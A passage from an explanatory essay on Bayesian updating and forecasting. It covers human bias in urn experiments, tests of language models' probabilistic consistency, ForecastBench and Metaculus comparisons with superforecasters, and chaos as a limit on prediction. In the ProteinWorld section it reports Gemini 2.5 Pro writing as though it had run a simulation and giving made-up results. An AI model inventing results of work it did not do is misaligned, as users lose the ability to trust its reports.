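Most students' beliefs were biased, but their decisions were good. Mu and colleagues measured decision quality with "decision efficiency", a person's expected chance of picking the right cage divided by a perfect Bayesian's. The Virginia students scored 96%, assuming each would have picked the cage they rated as more likely.

The choice depends only on which side of 50% your belief falls. Someone who gives both the prior and the sample half their proper weight will believe the odds in favour of cage A are 3 to 1 when the correct odds are 9 to 1. They will say 75% instead of 90%, but still pick A. Most mistakes happen when the correct probability is close to 50%, where they make little difference. If A's correct probability is 52%, picking B lowers your chance of being right by only 4 percentage points, to 48%. Picking B when A's probability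 is 90% lowers it by 80 points, but few people make that mistake.

Random error can do more damage than bias. In the California data, the students who gave the sample too much weight had an efficiency of about 95%, while the most erratic fifth, whose beliefs showed no clear bias, had an efficiency of only 82%.

A score of 96% slightly overstates how well people did. In the California trials, even a perfect Bayesian would have picked the right cage only 70% of the time, so tossing a coin would have given an efficiency of 71%. The students there averaged about 93%, which means they were right about 65% of the time, three quarters of the way from the coin's 50% to the perfect Bayesian's 70%.

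The result also depends on the payoffs. In these experiments, the penalty for wrongly saying A was the same as for wrongly saying B. If wrongly saying A were penalized four times as heavily, it would be worth saying A only if its probability were above 80%. At a true probability of 90%, the Bayesian would say A, while the person who believes 75% would say B and do worse on average. Mu and colleagues prove that only someone with exactly Bayesian beliefs and no random error will choose well whatever the payoffs. For a doctor deciding whether to operate, the two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad, so her miscalibrated beliefs are likely to matter more than those of a student in the laboratory.

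An April 2025 draft by Mu and colleagues described people as closely resembling Bayesians on average. The December version, with nearly the same data, strongly rejects the idea that their choices follow Bayes' rule. People choose nearly as well as a Bayesian would, but most don't base those choices on Bayesian beliefs.

Some researchers think that many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts. Lieder and Griffiths call their version of this view resource rationality. Another version is that laboratory problems are unusual. John Hutchinson and Robert Meyer wrote in 1994 that optimal solutions exist for only a small number of well-specified problems, whereas people evolved to cope with a huge variety of badly specified ones.

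Conservatism is the easiest bias to defend in this way, because evidence outside a laboratory may not be what it seems. If a doctor thinks there is one chance in five that a mammogram result is no better than a coin toss, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to under 5, and the correct probability of cancer falls from 9.2% to about 4.6%. Someone who habitually discounts evidence a little might do well in ordinary life but look biased in a bingo-cage experiment. This defence doesn't apply to the gynaecologists, who gave the evidence too much weight.

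### ChatGPT in the same experiments

Mu and colleagues gave three generations of ChatGPT the Virginia task and a version of the cage task that El-Gamal and Grether had run in Wisconsin. They followed the original instructions and let the models write out their reasoning. They had a newer model grade 500 of each generation's Wisconsin answers for mistakes, and checked a sample of the grades by hand.

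| | Efficiency, Virginia task | Efficiency, Wisconsin task | Answers that ignored the prior | Answers with a wrong posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 96.5% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 75.0% | 84.9% | 82.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 93.0% | 96.0% | 1.4% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99.4% | 97.5% | 0.6% | 21.8% |

By a rough calculation from the design, flipping a coin would also score around 70% on the Virginia task, so GPT-3.5 was hardly better than chance there. The probabilities it reported were almost unrelated to the correct ones. It usually picked whichever cage better matched the sample, as if there were no prior.

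GPT-4 nearly always took the prior into account but made arithmetic errors in 72% of its answers. Most of these errors didn't change its choice, for the same reason that people's biases often didn't change theirs. GPT-4o made far fewer arithmetic errors, but in 4.6% of its answers it picked the cage that was less likely according to its own reasoning. It tended to report exact fractions with many digits, which Mu and colleagues think made the final comparison harder.

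All three models are now outdated, and a brief test of a later model, o1, in the original study gave an efficiency close to 100%. The study calls GPT-4o's performance superhuman. That is fair for the Virginia task, but on the Wisconsin task GPT-4o beat the average student by one percentage point, and the best group of students scored 99.5%.

Problems about balls and urns appear in many textbooks, so a model could have learned the exercise without the general skill. Mu and colleagues found similar results when they replaced the balls and cages with fish and ponds, but that problem is not very different. A better test would use several rounds of evidence and a problem that appears in no textbook.

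### Bets that lose whatever happens

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built such a test in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, but they first asked whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with each other. The classic way to check is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by your stated probabilities but together lose you money whatever happens. Such a set exists exactly when your probabilities break the axioms of probability.

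In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In a separate conversation, it gave an 88% chance that China would not. Given those estimates, it should be willing to pay 35 cents for a ticket worth $1 if China does either, and 88 cents for a ticket worth $1 if China does neither. If it bought both, it would spend $1.23 and get back $1, losing 23 cents whatever happened.

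The researchers checked three rules, with ten sets of questions for each:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, which the Taiwan answers violate.
- An event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. This is the same kind of mistake as thinking that Bill is more likely to be a jazz-playing accountant than to play jazz.
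- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Gemini gave 3% to at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, and 10% to a death toll that would "reach four figures".

When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the violation rate was above 50% for nearly every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions one after another in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 3 of the 30 cases, and the smaller Gemma 4 31B in one. The rate also fell sharply for Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode (a setting in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers).

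The failures across conversations are less serious than they look, because Filbry and colleagues counted any difference as a violation, however small, and ran the models at a setting that adds some randomness to each answer. A person who says 50% on Monday and 52% on Friday would also fail by that standard. A few of the paired questions also aren't quite equivalent. For example, a court can temporarily block a set of postal voting rules without striking them down. But a gap of 23 percentage points in the answers about Taiwan is too large to be explained by these factors.

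The successes within one conversation are also limited evidence of stable beliefs. Once a model has written 35%, that number is in the conversation, and the model only has to subtract it from 100% to be consistent. This shows that it can apply the rule, but not that it had a settled opinion about Taiwan before anyone asked. Filbry and colleagues likewise conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have nothing that keeps their beliefs the same from one conversation to the next. An AI system doing research over months would need its beliefs stored somewhere, which they recommend.

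### Twenty Questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues then used two tasks to test belief updating directly. In one, 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. It keeps a list of candidates and, after each answer, rates how well each animal fits all the answers so far. The game has no table of correct probabilities, so the researchers checked whether these overall ratings agreed with the products of the model's own ratings for single answers. If it rates an otter at 0.9 on one answer and 0.5 on another, and a duck at 0.9 on both, the products are 0.45 and 0.81, so the otter should end up five ninths as probable as the duck.

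In ProteinWorld, the model has to identify which of eight proteins it has by choosing experiments. The proteins, their attributes and the experiments are fictional, with invented names and random numbers, so no model could have seen them in training. The prompt contains the prior, the exact statistical distributions and the results so far, and the model must give the posterior. There is a correct answer, which in the simple version anyone could work out with a calculator.

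In one example, four proteins were equally likely at the start, and an experiment then measured one attribute at −1.47. That result is about 29 times as likely if the protein is Xylocorein as if it is Nebulase, and it practically rules out the other two. The correct updated probabilities are 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase. Without reasoning mode, Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3% and 35.7%, so it favoured the right protein but gave the evidence far too little weight. With reasoning mode on, it worked through the formula and gave exactly 96.7% and 3.3%.

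The full test covered five models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Qwen 3.6 35B and two versions of Gemma 4. It compared each model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments and questions. Without reasoning mode, every model's final probability for the true answer was at least 30 percentage points below the ideal reasoner's on both tasks. The weaker models almost never identified the animal, and on ProteinWorld they did no better than guessing.

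Three of the five models have a reasoning mode, and turning it on closed most of the gap. On the simple version of ProteinWorld, their posteriors were close to exact after any number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B found the right protein as reliably as the ideal reasoner. In 20 Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld came from arithmetic mistakes and from running out of tokens before the last step. The models also kept checking their answers for thousands of words after getting them right.

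The hard version of ProteinWorld makes the attributes depend on each other in ways that leave no formula for the answer. The usual remedy is sampling. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint, but it had no way to run a simulation. It wrote as if it had run one anyway, and reported made-up results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it fell back on rough approximations and ruled out two proteins that were still quite possible. With a tool for running Python code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples per protein. For one set of results its answers were:

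| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

Once Somatoplexin's probability is set to zero, no later experiment can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior. Not every reasoning model invents a simulation. Gemma identified that it had no code to run and went straight to approximating.

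None of these was among the strongest models when the paper appeared in October 2026. The open models have at most 35 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025. Stronger models would presumably do at least as well. Progress on this kind of task has been quick. Earlier in 2026 another group had published BED-LLM, a framework that uses a model only for small, separate judgements and does all the updating outside the model, because models at the time weren't reliable enough to do more. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt the framework for 20 Questions and found that current reasoning models did as well without it.

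This is good evidence for part of the accuracy claim. Given a well-defined problem and a computer, a machine can now set up the calculation, identify when it has no exact solution, write the program and get nearly the right posterior. Few people could do that quickly. But a statistician with the same computer would get the same answer, and ProteinWorld supplies the prior and every likelihood. In real science, finding those numbers is most of the work. In 20 Questions the model has to estimate them itself, but the test only measures whether its answers are consistent with those estimates, so a model could pass even if its estimates were wrong.

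### When nobody asks for a calculation

Reasoners are seldom told to update on the evidence they meet. When a user mentions something relevant in passing, a good reasoner adjusts unprompted. The Wisconsin task offers a little evidence on this, because GPT-4 was asked only for a cage and used the prior without being told to. But anyone who has taken a statistics course would recognise that question as an exercise.

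*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measures how language models update their beliefs without instructing them to update. It uses models that had only learned to predict text, and looks at the probabilities they give to different continuations. In a conversation about literature, for example, it measures how much more probable a model finds Jane Austen than William Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite author, and how that ratio changes if the speaker has just said that they prefer social observers. The model also gives the probability that an Austen fan, or a Shakespeare fan, would make that remark. Bayes' rule uses these two probabilities to determine how far the ratio should move.

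Over 6,460 such cases, every model revised its beliefs in roughly the right way. The correlation between the actual changes and the changes Bayes' rule required was about 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen model with nearly 15 billion parameters. This correlation rose steadily with model size across five families of models, and its own correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906.

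But every model also revised its beliefs too little. For the large Qwen model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 100 multiplied them by only about nine. This looks like conservatism, with a β of about 0.5 in Grether's formula. Imran and colleagues aren't sure why, though they suspect a link with how improbable the remarks were as text. Noise in the measured likelihoods would produce the same pattern. The bigger models were somewhat less conservative, but the study included none above 15 billion parameters. In 2023, Lukas Fluri and colleagues found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although GPT-4 did better on other tests of consistency.

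Cheng and colleagues tested larger models on a more realistic task, using trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In one case, a woman accused a man of tearing a banknote from her hand and insisted that she had not been drunk. The models saw the evidence in three instalments, starting with evidence for the prosecution in some runs and for the defence in others. The order shouldn't affect a Bayesian's final belief, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

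Without instructions on how to update their beliefs, large models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved roughly like Bayesians, with some predictable deviations, and the order of the evidence had only some effect. When the pieces of evidence were nearly independent, the models' beliefs correlated moderately with calculated posteriors. Smaller models did worse. The moderate correlation is hard to interpret because the calculated posteriors rely on another AI model's ratings of the strength of each piece of evidence. Human raters largely agreed with those ratings, but a model that rated a witness's evidence differently could update perfectly and still score lower.

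Order had a bigger effect in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026). The researchers told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They asked how likely it was that the man was the doctor, then said that one of the two had recently performed surgery and asked again. They also asked, either at the start or at the end, what percentage of nurses perform surgery. The models' answers were about as close to Bayes' rule as those of people in an earlier study.

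The models nearly always answered that no nurses perform surgery, which implies that whoever performed it must be the doctor. Claude gave this conclusion a probability of 100% all 210 times when it answered the question about nurses first, but typically 95% when that question came last. People showed a weaker version of this effect. As in the Dutch-book results, the model became consistent once the relevant number was in its context.

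The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to a different task, in which Vitali and Banaji asked the models to judge the competence and morality of a person who had reasoned in the same statistical way about a man and a woman. The models condemned the reasoning they had used themselves, as people do, but more strongly. Whether or not that reasoning is morally wrong, the models' skill at the calculation did not carry over to judging someone else who had done it. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

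In their 2026 paper *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, Chacha Chen and colleagues compared models' stated posteriors with those implied by the same models' stated priors and likelihoods. These studies suggest that, by default, models update in roughly the right direction but by the wrong amount, and not always in the same way. They also suggest that models become much more accurate when a prompt or a reasoning mode makes them do the calculation explicitly. The gynaecologists also did much better after Gigerenzer showed them how to set up the problem.

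### Teaching a model to update

Developers could also train models to update well without a written calculation. Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried this in a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, and Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues repeated and extended the work in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (2026). In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights that differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. It then learns which flight the user preferred, and has to work out from these choices what the user cares about.

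Qiu's team trained one copy of a model on the user's actual choices, which were the correct answers, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because the assistant also has to guess. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the two copies of Gemma 2 9B, the copy trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the ideal recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the user's choices. Without either kind of training, the model was close to the 33% that guessing would give.

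A likely reason is that early on there is too little evidence to tell what the user wants. Someone who once picked a cheap direct flight may choose the next one because it leaves in the morning, a preference nobody could have inferred from the first choice. Training on the second choice rewards the model for a lucky guess, whereas the Bayesian's recommendation shows what the evidence so far supports.

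The score measures agreement with the Bayesian assistant, so the comparison favours the copy that learned from it. But there are other signs that this copy learned more than a list of answers. Its uncertainty followed the assistant's more closely (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.30 for the other copy), and when it was wrong it usually leaned towards the assistant's second choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both copies, and these were more accurate in the copy that had learned from the Bayesian assistant. Transplanting its estimates into the other copy improved that copy's recommendations, though not to the same level. So at least part of the skill came from more accurate beliefs about the user, which the network then used to choose its recommendations.

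This kind of training needs an ideal reasoner to learn from. A computer can easily supply one for a choice among three flights with four features. But nobody can calculate the ideal posterior for a disputed scientific theory or for the political events that forecasters try to predict, so developers have to train on what happened and hope that enough cases average out the luck.

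## Forecasting real events and the limits of prediction

A forecaster can give a probability that a government will fall by June, then check whether it does. Comparing a few hundred such forecasts with what happened shows fairly well whose beliefs are more accurate. This makes forecasting a good test of the accuracy claim outside textbook problems, because no one gives the forecaster a prior or a likelihood.

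### Scoring a forecaster

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For N yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$BS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. (Some researchers use Brier's original version, which doubles every figure.)

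Suppose it rains on half of all days in some town. Anna says 50% every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of those days, but her forecasts are useless and she scores 0.25. Ben studies the sky and says 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest, and it rains exactly that often. He scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Carla sorts the days as Ben does but says 100% and 0%, and scores 0.20.

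The score can be split into parts that separate these faults. The town's weather contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is Anna's score. Ben's ability to tell wet days from dry ones subtracts (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. Carla gets the same reduction, but her overconfidence adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Anyone who has seen Carla's record could correct her forecasts by reading 80% whenever she says 100%, without knowing anything about weather. Anna can improve only by finding something that distinguishes one day from another.

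### What the best human forecasters did

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts for about two decades and found that on long-range questions the experts did no better than attentive newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the experts failed because the task was impossible. They asked readers to imagine that the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, in which case the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody could have known how.

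Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, asked about nearer events. It competed in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the EU on 1 June 2012. After each year the project named about the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. Sotala reviews their results in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). They scored 0.25 on the doubled scale in the first year, against 0.37 for the other volunteers, and 0.07 in the second. The questions differed between the two years, so the drop doesn't measure how much the superforecasters had improved.

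According to Sotala, their forecasts 300 days ahead were also more accurate than other people's at 100 days. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* gives 60 days instead of 100, but it uses a different measure, the ability to tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects they forecast. Much of their skill was in breaking questions into parts. One question was whether an investigation of Yasser Arafat's remains would find traces of polonium, a radioactive poison. Bill Flack, a superforecaster, began by asking what it would take for the answer to be yes. Polonium decays quickly, so he first checked whether a laboratory could still detect it after so many years, and only then considered who might have poisoned Arafat. Superforecasters also tended to start from base rates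 and to revise their forecasts often, in small steps.

Combining forecasts also helped. If two people start at 50% and each moves to 70% after seeing an independent piece of evidence, someone who saw both pieces should say about 84%. The project's best algorithms therefore averaged many forecasts and moved the result further from 50%. They were on the right side of 50% in 86% of daily forecasts.

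Tetlock and others have reported that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. However, the method of pooling may explain part of the gap, because the analysts' forecasts were combined by an internal prediction market and the volunteer forecasters' by a well-tuned algorithm.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the longest-running comparison between superforecasters and AI systems. Its questions are only about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have learned the answers. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and half are "market" questions from prediction platforms.

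The best system in 2025 was GPT-4.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave it a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. They seem to have done so slightly early. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the start-up Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 15%.

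On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results. Those questions suit machines because they mostly require looking up data and computing base rates. Market questions more often concern one-off events. The leaderboard scores them on an index where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, as Epoch AI explains. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April that superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8. By 11 August, Cassi led by 76.6 to 75.6.

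The superforecasters behind those numbers forecast only once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that comparing improving machines with a two-year-old snapshot isn't a real contest. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself says that its statistical method for linking the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

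In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated the scores from the published data and examined another weakness of the market questions. The prompt for each question includes the platform's own price from ten days earlier, which already sums up what a crowd believes. A program that only copied this price would score about 70.9, and three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard score no better. ForecastBench's own test models averaged 68.1 with the price. Without it they averaged 51.5, which is hardly better than guessing.

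The superforecasters saw the price too, and one wrote that the current 36% seemed about right. They and Cassi are the only entries for which the evidence comes close to showing that they added information beyond the price. On the 57 resolved market questions from the human round, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083, while the market price on the day the forecasts were due scored 0.100. By chance alone, a result like theirs would be unusual for a forecaster picked in advance, but much less unusual for the best of the 527 entries that Dominus tested.

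On half of the market questions, the price is also within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves a better forecaster little room to improve on it. The published index also shifts with the difficulty of the whole set of questions. The superforecasters lost 4.7 points between April and August, although their forecasts had not changed.

Some earlier claims of parity rested on events that had already happened, so a search engine could leak the answer by returning an article written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes a system called AIA Forecaster that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two old ForecastBench rounds. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results, more than enough to matter for a margin of 0.003. They also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from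 the market's.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a cleaner comparison. In spring 2026, ten of its professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals answered in private so that the bots couldn't copy them. They had three days per question, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half. Metaculus had picked the bot team by performance on 198 other questions. For yes-or-no questions, it took each team's median forecast and scored the bots as 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened, so a score of zero is a tie.

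| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability for the true outcome, relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – | 99.7% |

The ratios in the last column are calculated from the scores and are only typical values, because results varied widely between questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) provides the summer figures and estimates a 93.5% chance that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much. The machines have therefore drawn level as a team, though neither season had enough questions to rule out a modest lead for either side.

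Individually, the best people still beat every bot. Nine of the ten Pros did so in spring, and four did in summer. The bots seem to gain more from pooling, probably because the Pros could read each other's forecasts and so made more of the same mistakes. But when Wilson combined all 274 of the summer's bots, the score fell to −12.08, because most of them were much worse than the top ten.

One side experiment tested whether better reasoning helps when the evidence stays the same. Metaculus ran each of eight models twice with the same prompt, once at a standard setting and once at a setting that allowed more reasoning. All eight did better with more reasoning. GPT-5.1, with the same news search both times, went from 4.6 to 11.3 on a scale where zero is the average competitor. The eight results aren't fully independent because all the models answered the same questions, but they suggest that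 the standard versions could have made better use of the news they had read.

Press reports paid more attention to the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. In the spring Cup, people had taken the first two places and a bot came third. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches against the Pros, because the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best and, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, it has only about fifty questions, so luck counts for a lot.

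### Why the machines caught up

Some of the machines' success comes from gathering more evidence. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes a bot that read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government PDFs for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He used to think machines would lose because they lack a feel for how things tend to go, but he now thinks people often rely on that feel because the full analysis would take too long. He says the bots are still sometimes overconfident, and that they miss connections other forecasters would make.

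Speed matters here mainly because questions have deadlines. A superforecaster with a month and a translator could read the same PDFs, but would in practice be slower and more expensive. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### How chaos limits a forecast

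Two teams that tie could both be near the limit of what anyone can know, or both be far below it. Their Brier scores alone don't show which, because the lowest achievable score depends on the questions. No forecaster can expect to beat 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin, while an astronomer scores zero on next year's eclipses. For some physical systems, though, researchers can estimate the limit.

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Edward Lorenz ran into this in 1961, when he restarted a computer simulation of weather with 0.506 in place of 0.506127 and got completely different weather. If the initial error is ε₀ and grows as ε₀e^(λt), it reaches some intolerable size Δ after a time

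$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}$$

If errors grow exponentially at rate λ, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. When errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day and the gain is about 20 days. Gaining another 20 days requires measurements a thousand times more precise again. A more intelligent forecaster might design better instruments or remove errors from the model, but the length of the forecast would still grow only with the logarithm of the precision.

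The atmosphere is harder to predict than this formula implies, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could impose an absolute limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide turns over in about 63% of the time. If each halving of the smallest measurable detail adds only 63% as much forecast time as the one before, then infinitely many halvings add a total of only 1/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7, times what the first one did. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that the limit for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes is about two weeks, and that measuring the initial conditions ten times more accurately than today would add at most five days to current forecasts.

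Machine learning has moved weather forecasts closer to that limit. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from about four decades of past weather, beat the leading European physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. FuXi, from Fudan University, extended useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns from 9.25 days to 10.5. Both start from essentially the same measurements as physics-based models, so they improved forecasts by making better use of existing data. Meteorologists had been gaining about a day per decade, so this was fast progress, but next month's storms remain as unpredictable as before.

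The two-week figure may be too low. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim searched for the starting conditions that would have made GraphCast's forecasts accurate, and with those conditions its skill lasted beyond 30 days. They could find them only because they knew the later weather. Part of the adjustment also made up for GraphCast's flaws, since the same starting conditions helped a different model much less. Tobias Selz and George Craig had also found that a learned model of this kind didn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so it is doubtful that such models can reliably measure the limit.

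### Whether this limits a superintelligence

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts argued in 2023 that chaos makes some things unpredictable even to a superintelligence. One of their examples was pinball. Suppose each bounce off a round bumper multiplies an error in the ball's position by five. You would need to know the ball's starting position to within less than the width of an atom to predict its position after 12 bounces to within a centimetre. A mind that thought a million times faster would face the same problem. They also considered whether human brains are chaotic. If they are, nobody could predict in detail what a particular person will do far in the future.

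Chaos rules out less than this may suggest. It doesn't prevent us from predicting averages, so anyone can predict that July in Berlin will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any day. It also does little to limit forecasts of events well inside the horizon. Nobody has measured a λ for politics, and it isn't obvious that predicting whether a parliament will pass a bill next month is like predicting the twelfth bounce of a pinball.

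The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that limits on prediction are limits on intelligence, because uncertainty builds up as you look further ahead until more computing power stops helping. Sotala accepts that such limits exist, but replies that their existence doesn't show humans are anywhere near them. He points to the superforecasters, amateurs who did much better than other forecasters at predicting events 100 days ahead and whose forecasts were still useful at 300 days. He concludes that the other forecasters had not reached the limit.

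He then argues, from research on firefighters, chess masters and others, that experts are good because they have a store of learned patterns and can run a situation forward in their minds. People acquire both abilities through practice with quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters get that feedback every day and are good at their job. Intelligence analysts have a poor record, and they face a new kind of problem each time and often never learn whether they were right. An AI system could improve on people by recognizing more patterns and simulating more possibilities. It could also get feedback that people can't, because a person who has learned the result can't try again from scratch. Developers can give a bot only the information available before some past event, score its forecast, change its instructions and run it again with no memory of the first attempt.

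Sotala's argument is sound within its limits, but the superforecasters' record covers only events less than a year away. It doesn't show that a better mind could have foreseen Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Ten years after he wrote, AI systems have roughly matched the best people at these short-range forecasts, and no live test has shown them clearly ahead. The next few years of tournaments should be more informative. If AI systems do much better than the Pros, then it was possible to forecast better than the best humans. If they stall at about the human level despite reading more, the limit may be the evidence, or the systems' dependence on human writing and market prices.

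Forecasters who do well on average can still do badly on a particular subject, such as AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, which the article counts among their failures. These questions all depend on the same underlying trend, so the failures may be one mistake repeated. Base rates may also be a poor starting point when a field is changing quickly.

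### Steering what you can't predict

Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and aim, rather than predicting twelve bounces. Similarly, nobody can forecast the temperature outside a house at noon six months from now to within a degree, but a thermostat makes it easy to forecast the temperature inside. It measures the temperature every few minutes and corrects any error, so errors have only minutes to grow. In terms of the formula, an agent that corrects itself at intervals of length s faces error growth of e^(λs) between corrections, however distant its goal is.

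Chaos can even help an agent that can intervene, because small pushes have large effects. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system close to a regular pattern. NASA had already used the sensitivity of orbits near the Earth and Moon to send an old spacecraft past a comet in 1985 with very little fuel.

Other strategies don't require much control over events either. Kahneman and Klein described poker and warfare as uncertain but "highly valid", meaning that there are reliable signs of which moves improve your chances. A poker player can't predict the next card but can still come out ahead over ten thousand hands. A company that can't tell which of its suppliers will fail can hold spare stock. So a limit on what an agent can predict doesn't put the same limit on what it can achieve.

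This argument has limits. A thermostat is no use without a heater, and an agent that wants to steer an economy needs the means to act on it as well as good judgement. Corrections also have to come faster than errors grow, which is hard when each measurement takes months. Opponents can make themselves unpredictable on purpose, as poker players do when they bluff.

An agent that steers also has to forecast what would happen under each action it could take, whereas most tournaments test only forecasts of what will happen. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "if" questions about a year ago and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Even a correct answer can mislead, because a party may be more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad, and its victory can then predict a bad economy without causing one.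 Nobody can rerun a real election to check, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see how the game turns out.

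## Whether better reasoning leads to better choices

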